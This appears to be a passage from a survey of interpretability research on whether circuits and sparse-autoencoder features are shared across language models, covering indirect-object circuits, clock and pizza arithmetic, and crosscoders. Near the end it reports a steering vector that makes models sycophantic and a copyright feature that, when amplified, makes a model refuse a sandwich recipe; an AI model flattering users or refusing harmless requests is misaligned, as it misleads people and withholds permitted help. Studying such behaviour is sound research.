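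Merullo and colleagues then intervened on four heads in the middle layers to make them act as they do on the name task, and accuracy rose to 93.7%. The heads after them changed as expected from the name circuit. This suggests that "indirect object circuit" is too narrow a name for what might be better described as a mechanism for choosing one of several items in the prompt and copying it. Because that description covers more tasks, researchers can look for the mechanism in a new model with more than one kind of prompt. But circuits for different tasks do not always overlap. Merullo and colleagues point to a circuit that other researchers found in GPT-2 small for comparing years, which shares essentially no heads with the name circuit.

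### Pythia, Mamba and larger models

Tigges and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tracked how Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters performed the task during training. The components that support it emerged after similar numbers of training tokens at every size, though larger models tended to use more of them. Some heads lost their role and others took it over, while the algorithm stayed the same. A list of heads can therefore become outdated within a single training run, even when the description of the algorithm is still correct.

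*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* draws on circuit maps of the Pythia and GPT-2 families. It reports that the Pythia models share a circuit that differs from the one in the GPT-2 models.

Mamba has no attention heads, so the original map of the circuit can't apply to it directly, but the techniques used to make the map transferred better. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, adapted those techniques and partly reverse-engineered how Mamba does the task. They found a bottleneck at layer 39, which moves information about each name one position forward and stores the names in a form that a linear function can read. This shift resembles the one in Mamba's version of induction.

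In 2023, Lieberum and colleagues made the first attempt at circuit analysis in a much larger model, using a different task. They studied how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, picks the letter of the right answer to a multiple-choice question. The standard techniques worked at that size and identified a small set of heads and MLPs that produced the answer. Explaining what those heads computed was harder. Some of them seemed to represent an item's place in a list, but this only partly explained their behavior when the researchers replaced the usual answer letters with random ones. Researchers still commonly find the important parts of a large model before they can say what those parts do.

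Automated searches show the same split between finding and explaining. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) ran an automated search on the name task in six models from different families. The search uses gradients to estimate how much each head or MLP matters. In one test, which patches activations, the selected components recovered at least 91% of the behavior in every model. A second test kept the selected components and set everything else to zero. The score was 1.00 in Phi-2, 0.80 in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 0.70 in GPT-2 small and 0.54 in Pythia-1.4B, but 0.35 in Llama-3.2-1B and 0.24 in Gemma-2-2B. Wang and colleagues had found that setting outputs to zero gives noisy results, because later parts of a model may rely on their average values, so the low scores for Llama and Gemma might be due more to the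 test than to the models.

Even a good score would not show that a model uses the known circuit. Seth and colleagues also ran six search methods on GPT-2 small, where the main heads are known. One method scored 0.89 and 1.00 on the two tests, but its 15 highest-ranked components included none of the 15 known heads used for comparison. Twelve of those components were MLPs, which the original map leaves out. The searches on Llama, Gemma and Qwen therefore show that a subset of components can perform much of the task, but not that the subset contains S-inhibition heads or name movers.

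### A test that compares whole representations

Identifying each head's function by hand takes a lot of work, and the same function can involve more heads in one model than in another. Two recent methods therefore compare models without matching their heads.

The first is the congruity test that Sun and Toneva propose in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations*. To compare models A and B, the test creates variants of A by altering components outside A's circuit, which should leave its way of doing the task unchanged. It then measures whether A's internal representations are closer to those of a variant of A or to those of B, where "close" means that a linear transformation can turn one set into the other. It does the same starting from B, and repeats both comparisons over n rounds. If s is the number of times that the variant is at least as close, the score is

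congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|

If A and B use the same algorithm, B should be about as close to A as A's own variants are. The variants then win about half of the 2n comparisons, so s is about n and the score is near 1. If the algorithms differ, the variants win nearly every comparison and the score is near 0.

Sun and Toneva first checked the test on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once, and generated 100 networks for each. Networks with the same algorithm scored high. The four algorithms based on sorting scored an average of 0.43 against one another and 0.01 against the two based on counting, so the score also seems to reflect partial similarity.

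Sun and Toneva compared GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.9 billion parameters on the indirect object task. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families, but 0.13 between them. However, Pythia-160M scored higher than expected with GPT-2 medium, as did Pythia-410M with GPT-2 small. Sun and Toneva suggest that similar name mover heads might explain these exceptions, but they haven't established this.

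The high scores within families support studying a smaller model in place of a larger one, such as Pythia-160M in place of Pythia-2.8B, if both do the task in the same way. The low score between families is harder to interpret. GPT-2 and Pythia also have different training data and tokenizers, which could make their representations differ for reasons unrelated to finding the indirect object. The test can check whether two circuits are equivalent, but researchers must first find the circuit in each model to determine which components are safe to alter.

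### A test that looks only at what the task needs

Schiffman (2026), in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*, ignores most of each model's activity. His method looks for a core, a small subspace of the activations that a task depends on. Let H be a matrix with one row of activations for each prompt, with the mean subtracted, and let J hold the gradients of the task's output with respect to those activations. The singular value decomposition

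HJᵀ = UΣVᵀ

ranks directions by how much they vary across prompts and how much they affect the output, taken together. The top r of them define the core. Schiffman then keeps only the core, removes it, or flips it by reflecting the activations about their mean within the core. He measures the result as an AUC, the probability that the model ranks a pair of opposite cases correctly: 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance and 0 means that every preference is reversed.

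Schiffman applied this to GPT-2 small, medium and large, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-32B. The first task was subject-verb agreement, in which "the key to the cabinets" needs "is" even though the nearer noun is plural. In every model, one direction in the late layers was enough to control agreement. Flipping it while a model wrote freely produced phrases like "all men is created equal", and the errors spread to verbs that he had not used to find the direction. Removing it brought agreement well below chance, perhaps because the prompts contain a second noun of the opposite number, which could still influence the verb once the subject's number is gone.

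Schiffman projected the same prompts onto each model's own direction and correlated the results across models. The correlations were 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 between families. Some correlation is inevitable, since any two directions that separate singular from plural subjects will correlate. But the correlations stayed positive after he controlled for whether each of the two nouns was singular or plural, so the directions also tended to rank prompts of the same type similarly by how strongly singular or plural they were. "One shared axis" therefore means that each model has its own axis, with different coordinates, that does the same job and orders prompts similarly.

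For the indirect object task, Schiffman first took a core from the final word alone, with 7 to 21 dimensions depending on the model. Keeping only this core preserved the right answer, and flipping it produced the wrong name. Removing it still left the AUC between 0.80 and 1.00, so the core was sufficient but not necessary. Backup heads like those in GPT-2 small are one known cause of this, although Schiffman attributes it to the computation being spread over several places.

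He used canonical correlation to measure how similar these cores were. For each pair of models, this method finds the combination of dimensions in one core that correlates most strongly with a combination in the other across the same prompts, then a second such combination, then a third. After he removed the effects of the task variables and the sentence template, the first three correlations averaged 0.65, 0.58 and 0.52 over the 15 pairs of models. When he shuffled the prompts so that each model saw a different sentence, they were 0.29, 0.25 and 0.23.

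Shuffling is an easy control to beat because it destroys every correspondence between two models, including those unrelated to the task. Random subspaces of the same size would be a harder control. Schiffman ran that control on a toy task, where the first two correlations reached 0.89 and 0.65 even for random subspaces, and only the third distinguished them from real cores. The figures for the name task therefore show that the models' states have something in common at the final word, but they are weak evidence that the shared part is specific to finding the indirect object.

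His results with two cores are stronger. He extracted one at the second mention of the repeated name and one at the final word. Removing both brought performance close to chance, and flipping either one reversed the answer. In all six models, the first core lay a quarter to halfway through the layers, and the second lay about three-quarters of the way through or later. In GPT-2 small, these locations are consistent with the older circuit map. The first core comes before the S-inhibition heads read from the repeated name. The second comes after those heads write to the final word and before the name movers use that output.

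Schiffman also fitted a matrix, A, that predicts the state of the second core from the state of the first. He then transferred A from one model to another using linear maps between their cores. To test each version of A, he swapped the first core's state for that of the opposite prompt. The table gives the share of the resulting change in the second core that each version predicted.

| Model | Parameters | Dimensions in the two cores | Model's own A | A carried from the other five models (average) |
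|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 124M | 14 + 2 | 87% | 89% |
| GPT-2 medium | 355M | 12 + 37 | 61% | 50% |
| GPT-2 large | 774M | 24 + 38 | 74% | 50% |
| Llama-3.1 | 8B | 32 + 35 | 81% | 63% |
| Gemma-2 | 9B | 64 + 79 | 83% | 59% |
| Qwen2.5 | 32B | 60 + 48 | 79% | 51% |

On average, a matrix carried over from another model predicted 60% of the change, compared with 77% for the target model's own matrix. Shuffling the alignment between models reduced the carried matrix's figure to about zero. GPT-2 small raises both averages, perhaps because its second core has only two dimensions to predict. Without it, they are about 55% and 76%. These results are good evidence that the models link the two steps in a similar way. Carrying a matrix over saves little work, however, because Schiffman had to extract both cores in the target model first.

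### Why the two tests can both be right

A congruity of 0.13 between families is compatible with a shared core in six models, because the two results measure different things. The congruity test checks whether another model is as close to a given model as a variant of that same model is. This standard is demanding, because two models could do a task in quite similar ways and still fail every time if the variant is always slightly closer. Schiffman's correlations test whether two models have more in common than chance would produce. A correlation of 0.65 passes that test but still leaves a lot of difference between the models.

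The tests also use different parts of the activations. Congruity compares whole representations, including much that the task may not use. The cores contain at most 4.8% of the dimensions at the two sites combined, and Schiffman chose them because they control the answer. If two families shared only the information about which name to avoid, their cores would align but their full representations might not.

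The two studies also compared different models. Sun and Toneva's low score is for GPT-2 against Pythia, which Schiffman did not test. He compared GPT-2 with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, which they did not test. Three of his 15 pairs are within the GPT-2 family, where the findings of both studies would lead us to expect agreement. It would be useful to run both tests on the same set of models and include Pythia in the search for cores.

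If both results hold up, they fit weak universality fairly well. The models pass information about the repeated name to the final word and use it to choose the other name. They differ in how they encode that information and in which components move it.

### Circuits that break when one head is removed

The number of heads a model relies on also seems to vary by family. *Architecture, Not Scale* (Venkatesh, 2026) compared three Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with three Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion. Venkatesh removed heads one at a time, starting with the most important, until performance on a task had fallen by 80%. The indirect-object task took two to five heads in Pythia and one in every Qwen model. Induction took 22 and 28 heads in the two larger Pythia models and two to six in Qwen. Recalling facts, such as the capital of France, took 50 to 135 heads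 in Pythia, measured on facts that all three Pythia models knew. For fact recall in Qwen, the results table gives one head for every model, but the text gives eight for the smallest.

Venkatesh attributes the difference to grouped query attention, which Qwen2.5 uses and Pythia does not. In this design, several heads share the parts that determine what they can look for and what they copy. He concludes that large models with this design may be easier to study than people assume. But Pythia and Qwen also differ in their data, tokenizers and training recipes, and he acknowledges that only a matched pair of models, one with grouped query attention and one without, could isolate the cause.

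A more basic problem is that the single head may not be specific to either task. In the two larger Qwen models, it is in the first attention layer, both for indirect objects and for facts. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped, the heads that choose the name come late, after earlier heads have detected the repetition. A first-layer head that the model needs for two unrelated tasks may do something basic to all text, in which case removing it would damage the model generally. Venkatesh shows that removing a random head from the middle layers does no harm, but this control doesn't test whether removing the first-layer head causes general damage. It would help to measure how well the model predicts ordinary text without that head.

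The models also gave the right name only a slightly higher probability than the wrong one on his sentences. The average logit difference in Pythia was 0.29 to 0.55, or odds of less than 2 to 1, so an 80% loss is a small change in absolute terms. His results suggest that the families really do differ in how easily their performance on the task can be disrupted, but they don't establish whether Qwen has a more compact version of the indirect object circuit.

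*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality*, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, also found that Qwen models differ from other model families. It studied how models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters decide which of two numbers is larger. Qwen models of different sizes had very similar circuits, in which a few attention heads wrote the signal that the answer depended on. In models from other families, this information appeared much earlier and was spread over many components. A small Qwen model was therefore a good guide to a larger one, but a poor one to another developer's model of about the same size.

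### Clocks and pizzas

Small networks trained on arithmetic give the clearest evidence that a task can have more than one solution. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong et al., 2023) showed that networks trained on clock arithmetic can learn at least two different algorithms.

The clock algorithm described earlier adds two numbers by adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face with 12 in the place of 0, the number 1 is at 30° and 3 is at 90°. These angles add to 120°, which is the position of 4.

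The pizza algorithm instead takes the midpoint between the two positions. Measured from the center, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies at 60°, and so does the midpoint of 0 and 4, though it is closer to the center. The numbers 7 and 9 also add up to 4 on a clock, and their midpoint lies at 240°, on the same line through the center but on the opposite side. Each possible sum has its own line, and the lines divide the face like cuts through a pizza. The network finds the sum by determining which line the midpoint is on.

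The two algorithms give a candidate answer c different scores. With ω as the angle between neighboring numbers, or a multiple of it, the scores are

clock: cos(ω(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(ω(a − b)/2)| · cos(ω(a + b − c))

Both are highest for the right answer, but the pizza score is weaker when a and b are far apart. For 5 and 11, which are opposite each other, the midpoint is the center. The center lies on every line, so the first factor is zero and every answer gets the same score. Networks avoid this problem by using several values of ω, since two numbers that are nearly opposite at one value can be close together at another. The extra factor also lets researchers tell the algorithms apart by checking whether a network's confidence depends on the distance between the two inputs.

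Zhong and colleagues found that modest changes to a network's design or its starting parameters could change which algorithm it learned. Networks with ordinary attention tended to learn the clock algorithm, while those whose attention was fixed to weight all positions equally tended to learn the pizza algorithm. Some learned more complicated algorithms, or ran several in parallel. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes a description general enough to cover such variants, but editing a particular network would still require knowing which variant it had learned.

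The group networks of Chughtai and colleagues vary in a different way, running the same algorithm with different matrices. The smallest interesting example is reordering three objects. The six possible reorderings correspond to the rotations and reflections of a triangle, each of which can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. To combine reorderings a and b, the network multiplies their matrices, then scores each candidate answer by multiplying the result by the inverse of the candidate's matrix and adding up the diagonal. The right candidate gives the identity matrix, which scores 2. A candidate that is off by a rotation scores −1, and one that is off by a reflection scores 0. For three objects, these are the only matrices that can distinguish all six reorderings. For five objects, several sets of matrices are suitable, and networks trained from different seeds used different sets.

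### Do the toy results apply to language models?

Like the seed comparison by He and colleagues, the toy results show that equal accuracy does not guarantee a shared circuit. It is less clear whether language models should vary as freely as the toy models do. In clock arithmetic modulo a prime, every frequency works equally well, but other tasks have a single most compact solution. Schiffman trained three small networks to predict a four-state sequence in which each state depends only on the one before. Their weights had almost nothing in common, and their cores pointed in nearly unrelated directions. Yet each core had three dimensions, their contents correlated at about 0.99 once he aligned them, and all three reproduced the rule that generated the sequence. Variation between networks may therefore depend mostly on how many equally good solutions a task has.

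The length of training also matters. Schiffman's networks for addition modulo 53 used different frequencies from one another when they first learned to generalize. As he kept training them with weight decay, a standard penalty on large parameters, they gradually added more frequencies, approaching all 26 possible ones. Networks that use every frequency can't differ in which ones they use, so some of the variation in toy networks may reflect when the researchers stopped training.

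Training may also lead language models to fewer distinct solutions than toy networks trained on a single task, because one component of a language model can serve many tasks. In GPT-2 medium, the heads that copy a name also copy a color, so a change that helped with one task might harm the other.

Mechanisms in the group networks seem to vary at random, but in language models the differences found so far are mainly between families. The two smaller GPT-2 models share the indirect object circuit, the Pythia models share theirs, and the Qwen models share one for comparing numbers. If the variation were random, models of different sizes in one family would disagree about as often as models from different families. A circuit from a small model is therefore a reasonable first hypothesis about a larger model in the same family. For a model in another family, the hypothesis has to be more general.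 For indirect objects, it would be that the model marks the repeated name in its early or middle layers and uses the mark at the final word. Researchers then have to identify again which components do this.

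## Do different models learn the same features?

Two models could use different attention heads for a task and still represent the same properties of the text, such as whether a noun is plural or whether a passage is about medicine. If so, a researcher who had catalogued one model's features would have a good idea of what the next model represents, but not where in the model to find it. To test whether models share features, researchers need a unit that they can identify in both models and a rule for deciding when two units match, and the results have depended heavily on both choices.

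### Neurons from five seeds

The most obvious unit to compare is the neuron. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-2 models trained from five random seeds, in both small and medium sizes. They ran 100 million tokens through the models, correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, and averaged the highest correlation from each of the four. With tens of thousands of candidates, some neurons will correlate by chance, so they repeated the procedure with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer and subtracted the result. They called a neuron universal if the difference was above 0.5.

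Just over 1% of neurons passed in both the medium model (1,253 of 98,304) and Pythia-160M, compared with 4.16% in GPT-2 small. The neurons that passed usually had a clear meaning. Some responded to a single letter, to a comma just before the current token, or to medical writing. One lowered the probability of numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years. The passing neurons had low values on most text and occasionally very high ones, as expected of neurons that each detect one thing.

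The 1% match rate shows that models rarely divide features among neurons in the same way, but it is much weaker evidence that they have different features. The models shared their architecture and training data, so this was about the easiest comparison possible, but many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes them a poor test of shared features. Suppose a neuron in one model responds equally to legal text and to French, and a neuron in another responds equally to legal text and to chess notation. If the three properties are independent and vary equally, the two neurons correlate at only 0.5, and they fail the test once the chance level is subtracted. Yet both models represent legal text, and the first may represent chess notation, and the second French, in other neurons.

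### How to compare two dictionaries

Sparse autoencoders offer a better unit because they can give each property its own entry, even when several properties share a neuron. An SAE takes a vector of activations h from the model and computes

z = σ(Wh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

The vector z has one value for each dictionary entry, often tens of thousands in total, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. The vector ĥ is the SAE's reconstruction of h. Training adjusts the parameters to make ĥ close to h while keeping z sparse, either by penalizing large values (an L1 penalty) or by retaining only the k largest (TopK).

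Each entry, or SAE feature, therefore has an activation pattern (its value in z on each token) and a direction (its column in D). Researchers can compare directions within one model, but across models they usually compare activations on the same text, because the two models' coordinates do not correspond.

These criteria can give opposite results. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) prove that two SAE features can have the same direction but never be active together, or have perpendicular directions but always be active together, with their activations in a fixed ratio. Both can happen even if the SAEs reconstruct the model's activations perfectly.

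Dictionaries can also divide the same information differently. One might have an entry for animals where another has an entry for dogs and an entry for all other animals. Suvorikova and colleagues define the activation similarity of features j and k as

ρ = E[z_j z_k] / √(E[z_j²] E[z_k²])

where E is the average over tokens. If the two narrow entries have the same strength as the broad one whenever they are active, and each accounts for half of its mean squared activation, each has a similarity of √0.5, or about 0.71, with the broad entry. If four entries divide it equally, the similarity falls to 0.5. A one-to-one match would make this look like disagreement even though no information is missing. The method that Suvorikova and colleagues propose avoids the problem by letting an entry spread its weight over several counterparts.

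### A transformer and a Mamba model

*Towards Universality* compared SAE features in Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba model. The two models use the same tokenizer and training data. The researchers trained an SAE with 24,576 features at each of Pythia's 12 layers and each of Mamba's 24. They then ran a million tokens through both models and matched each Pythia feature to the Mamba feature whose activations correlated most strongly with its own.

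Pythia features had an average correlation of 0.74 with their best matches in Mamba, and more than 30% had a match above 0.95. When the researchers compared neurons instead, they found almost no similarity. Matching features tended to occur at the same relative depth, so a feature at layer 5 of Pythia was most likely to have its match around layer 10 of Mamba.

An average of 0.74 is hard to judge without knowing what the procedure would give for two very similar models. The researchers therefore compared Pythia with a copy trained from another seed, and compared two sets of SAEs trained on the same Pythia model.

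| Pythia-160M compared with | What differs | Average best correlation |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, with new SAEs | SAE training | 0.81 |
| Pythia-160M from another seed | SAE training and model seed | 0.76 |
| Mamba-130M | SAE training, model seed and architecture | 0.74 |

Perfect agreement would score 1, so most of the gap between 0.74 and 1 exists even when the model is the same. Changing the model's seed lowers the score by another 0.05, and changing the architecture lowers it by only 0.02. These differences are rough. Mamba has twice as many layers as Pythia, so each Pythia feature had twice as many possible matches, which slightly favors Mamba. But the paper reports that matching in the opposite direction leads to the same conclusion, and a similar experiment with RWKV, another architecture, supported it.

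### The geometry of matched features

Two models might have matching features but arrange them differently. For example, the directions for "king" and "queen" could be close together in one model and far apart in the other. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) tested whether different models arrange their features similarly.

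They first paired each feature in one SAE with the feature in the other whose activations correlated most strongly with its own. They discarded pairs that responded mainly to punctuation, spaces or padding, and kept only pairs that shared at least one of their five most activating tokens. They also removed cases in which several features had the same partner. These filters usually left about 20% of the pairs.

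They then compared the directions of the remaining features using two measures that are unaffected by rotation. One was a version of the canonical correlation that Schiffman used for his cores. The other computed the distance between every pair of features within each model and tested whether the ranking of these distances was similar in the two models.

For layer 11 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 21 of Gemma-2-9B, the canonical correlation score was 0.70, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. The score for similarity of distances between features was 0.195, compared with 0.0004 for random pairing. So the two sets of feature directions largely line up after a linear transformation, but the distances between individual features agree only weakly. In the Pythia and Gemma comparisons, middle layers were the most similar, and the first layers showed no significant similarity.

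Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features related to a concept. The table gives the canonical correlation scores for one pair of layers in each family, with the average for random pairings in brackets. Gemma-1 and Gemma-2 are successive generations.

| Concept group | Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
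| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| People and roles | 0.50 (0.15) | 0.66 (0.15) |
| Nature | 0.50 (0.12) | 0.30 (0.11) |

All of these scores were significant except the one for countries in Gemma, which was based on only 21 features. The order of the groups differs between the families, so the table doesn't show that any one concept is always the most widely shared.

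These scores are hard to generalize because Lan and colleagues kept only the pairs most likely to match. A score of 0.70 therefore describes perhaps a fifth of the dictionary. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B, they kept 7% of the pairs and the score was 0.3. Random pairing is also an easy baseline to beat, as Schiffman's shuffled prompts were. The Gemma comparisons used only 22,500 tokens, so a feature active on one token in a thousand would appear about 22 times. The study gives good evidence that some groups of features are arranged similarly in related models, but it doesn't show how much of each model's dictionary is shared.

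### The same model can give two different dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed, using the same language model and the same text in the same order. They used an algorithm to find the best one-to-one matching between two dictionaries, once for the encoder vectors (the rows of W) and once for the directions in D. They counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

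By this rule, two SAEs with 32,768 features trained on a layer of Pythia-160M shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The share of features without a match fell only slowly as more SAEs were trained. With nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35% of a typical SAE's features had no match in any of the other eight.

Many unmatched features had a sensible interpretation. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description accurately predicted where it would be active. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to small groups of characters inside longer words. Paulo and Belrose concluded that an SAE usefully divides up a model's activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

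Earlier results were more encouraging. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that its training runs were robust across two seeds, and Paulo and Belrose cite work in which two SAEs on GPT-2 shared more than 90% of their features. Those SAEs were smaller and used an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose also found more agreement with L1 penalties than with TopK, and less agreement with larger dictionaries.

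They also learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so comparing them could overstate how well features match. Lan and colleagues took their Gemma 2 SAEs from this collection, but the problem is probably smaller when the two models differ in width, as Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B do.

A feature from an older model may have no match in a newer one for at least three reasons. The newer model may not represent the property, its SAE may have missed the property or split it among several entries, or the older model's SAE might not have produced the feature's entry with a different seed. Researchers can tell these apart only by retraining the SAEs with different seeds and checking how often the feature reappears within its own model. A match is easier to interpret, because random differences between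 SAEs are more likely to hide a shared feature than to create a false match.

### What the unstable features are

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev et al., 2026) measured this baseline for individual features, using 96 TopK SAEs trained on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. A feature counted as present in another SAE if that SAE contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a feature appeared in about 75% of the other 95 SAEs. About 52% of features were stable (present in at least 95% of the others), and about 10% were unstable (present in at most 5%).

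This figure is higher than 42% or 30%, but the studies aren't directly comparable. Gerasimov and colleagues examined a different model, used smaller dictionaries and did not require the encoder vectors to match. Dictionary size can make a large difference. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of features matched across seeds in dictionaries with 512 entries, 87.0% in those with 4,096 and 54.5% in those with 32,768. The largest dictionaries also kept more entries active at a time, which Paulo and Belrose found to reduce agreement.

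Gerasimov and colleagues found that the unstable features matter less to the model. Masking a set of stable features damaged the SAE's reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than masking four times as many unstable ones. They masked more unstable features because these are active less often, on 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable features. Suvorikova and colleagues found that in larger dictionaries, features with low mean squared activation accounted for a substantial part of the difference between SAEs.

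Together, the unstable features occupied much the same region of activation space from one SAE to the next, so they were not just noise. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one the stable features occupied. If the directions for several properties all lie in one plane, many different sets of directions can describe that plane about equally well, so each SAE might learn a different set. Gerasimov and colleagues built an artificial example in a space of 32 dimensions, with 80 features in general position and 20 confined to a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 features almost every time, but the other 20 had only about a 25% chance of reappearing under a new seed. This shows that the explanation could work, though Gerasimov and colleagues acknowledge that it may not account for every unstable feature in a real model.

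As a control, they also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random parameters. The stable share collapsed, even though automatic descriptions of the features could still score well. This matters for comparing models because it implies that stability reflects something the language model learned. It also means that a plausible description of a feature does not show that the feature would reappear.

Better training of SAEs has not solved the problem. In the main GPT-2 setting, the share of unstable features levelled off at around 8% after 10 billion tokens. SAEs with an L1 penalty had almost no unstable features, but they reconstructed the model's activations less accurately. *Towards Universality* used an L1 penalty, so its baseline of 0.81 may be too high for comparisons that use TopK SAEs. Its models were also small, and Paulo and Belrose's result for Llama suggests that larger models with larger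 dictionaries would have a lower baseline.

Another reply is that some of the disagreement between models is only a difference in coordinates. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) applied SAEs across seeds of a two-layer transformer and of Pythia-70M. The SAEs failed badly until the researchers rotated the activations, using a rotation learned from one batch. In Pythia-70M, the SAEs then explained 85–99% of the variance at the internal layers. The paper concludes that dictionaries are universal up to rotation. But reusing one SAE on rotated activations shows only that a single dictionary can describe both models. Paulo and Belrose trained a new SAE each time and found that it often learned different dictionary entries, even when no rotation was needed. Both results can be true, because many dictionaries may fit the same activations.

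### One dictionary for two models

If separate dictionaries introduce differences of their own, it makes sense to train a single dictionary, called a crosscoder, for both models. A crosscoder has an encoder and a set of directions for each model, but only one list of features. It combines the activations of models A and B on the same text to determine which features are active, then uses those features to reconstruct both models' activations. Each feature i therefore has two directions, d_i^A and d_i^B, which don't have to be matched afterwards.

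A feature that only model A uses should have a direction of almost zero length in model B. Researchers can measure this by the relative norm

R_i = ‖d_i^A‖ / (‖d_i^A‖ + ‖d_i^B‖)

which is about 0.5 for a shared feature and 1 for a feature exclusive to A. The measure is biased, however, because training rewards a crosscoder for finding features that help it reconstruct both models.

Before 2026, published work had used crosscoders only to compare a model with a fine-tuned version of itself. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) applied them to models from different developers, starting with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. In an ordinary crosscoder, even the 500 features most biased towards Llama had an average relative norm of 0.89, so they still helped reconstruct Qwen's activations.

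Jiralerspong and Bricken therefore divided the dictionary in advance. One part could encode and reconstruct only Llama's activations, another only Qwen's, and the rest was shared. They trained this version on 100 million pairs of activations from the middle layers, after aligning the text to account for the models' different tokenizers. It had 131,072 features, of which 5% were exclusive to one model. It explained 82% of the variance, the same as the ordinary crosscoder.

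To check that the shared part really lined up the two models, they used it to carry a direction from Llama to Qwen. They started with a sycophancy vector, which makes Llama flatter the user and agree with them. They had computed it without the crosscoder, and it did not closely match any single Llama feature in the dictionary (the highest cosine similarity was 0.38). They translated it in three steps:

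1. Find the shared features whose Llama directions are most similar to the vector.
2. Look up the Qwen directions of those features.
3. Average the Qwen directions, weighting each by the similarity found in the first step.

When Jiralerspong and Bricken added the vector carried over from Llama to Qwen's activations, Qwen became sycophantic in much the same way as Llama. This is useful evidence because the crosscoder was trained only to reconstruct activations, yet its paired directions also had similar effects on behavior. But the paper's main text supports the claim with sample replies and gives no effect size. It also doesn't compare the carried vector with one computed in Qwen, so we don't know how much of that vector's effect the carried one reproduces.

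### Which features recur, and which are specific to a model

Simple features matched best in *Towards Universality*. Feature pairs with correlations near 1 usually responded to individual tokens, such as a particular word, prefix, digit or punctuation mark. More complex features typically correlated at between 0.3 and 0.8, and those with the lowest correlations were mostly uninterpretable. The correlation may understate the agreement on complex features, because two features might respond to the same theme but differ in which examples they respond to most strongly.

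The results of Gerasimov and colleagues seem to show the opposite. Their descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings more often than those of stable features (38.9% compared with 11.3%), while descriptions of stable features more often mentioned phrases (32.0% compared with 4.1%). But their stable features also included single words and tight groups of synonyms, while the unstable ones more often responded to word fragments or formatting. A feature for a common word may therefore be very likely to recur, while one for a rare string of letters may not. The studies also made different comparisons, since Gerasimov and colleagues matched directions within one model and *Towards Universality* matched activations across two.

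Programming languages allow a different test because their grammar supplies a list of constructs in advance. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) examined 58 Python constructs and 57 Rust constructs in Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-V1-6.7B. For each construct, such as a "for" loop, the study identified the neurons that were active in every prompt containing it. It then calculated the share of these neurons that were not also active whenever the keyword appeared outside the construct, for example in a comment. The constructs ranked similarly by this share in both models, with correlations of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust.

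The method doesn't require matching neurons between models, but it can't show that both models represent a loop in the same way. The models also differed in where the signal specific to a construct was clearest, which was around layers 17 to 19 in Qwen and layers 6 to 7 in DeepSeek for both languages. By contrast, the relative depths were similar in Pythia and Mamba, which were trained on the same data. Wilam compared only Qwen and DeepSeek, so he could not identify which difference between them explained the difference in layers.

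The features that Jiralerspong and Bricken found in only one model mostly concerned politics and the developer's choices. Qwen had a feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, along with narrower ones for Taiwan and Hong Kong. Llama had one for American exceptionalism. In a second comparison, between OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B and a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3-8B, the OpenAI model had a feature for identifying itself as ChatGPT and another for refusing requests on copyright grounds. Strengthening the copyright feature made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

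To test whether these features were exclusive to one model, they learned a separate linear map between the two models and used it to translate each feature. They then steered one model with the original feature and the other with the translation, and a language model judged how similar the effects were. The main political features had strong effects in their own model and almost none in the other. This rules out a close equivalent that the map could reach, but the map might be less accurate for some directions than for others, so an equivalent could still exist.

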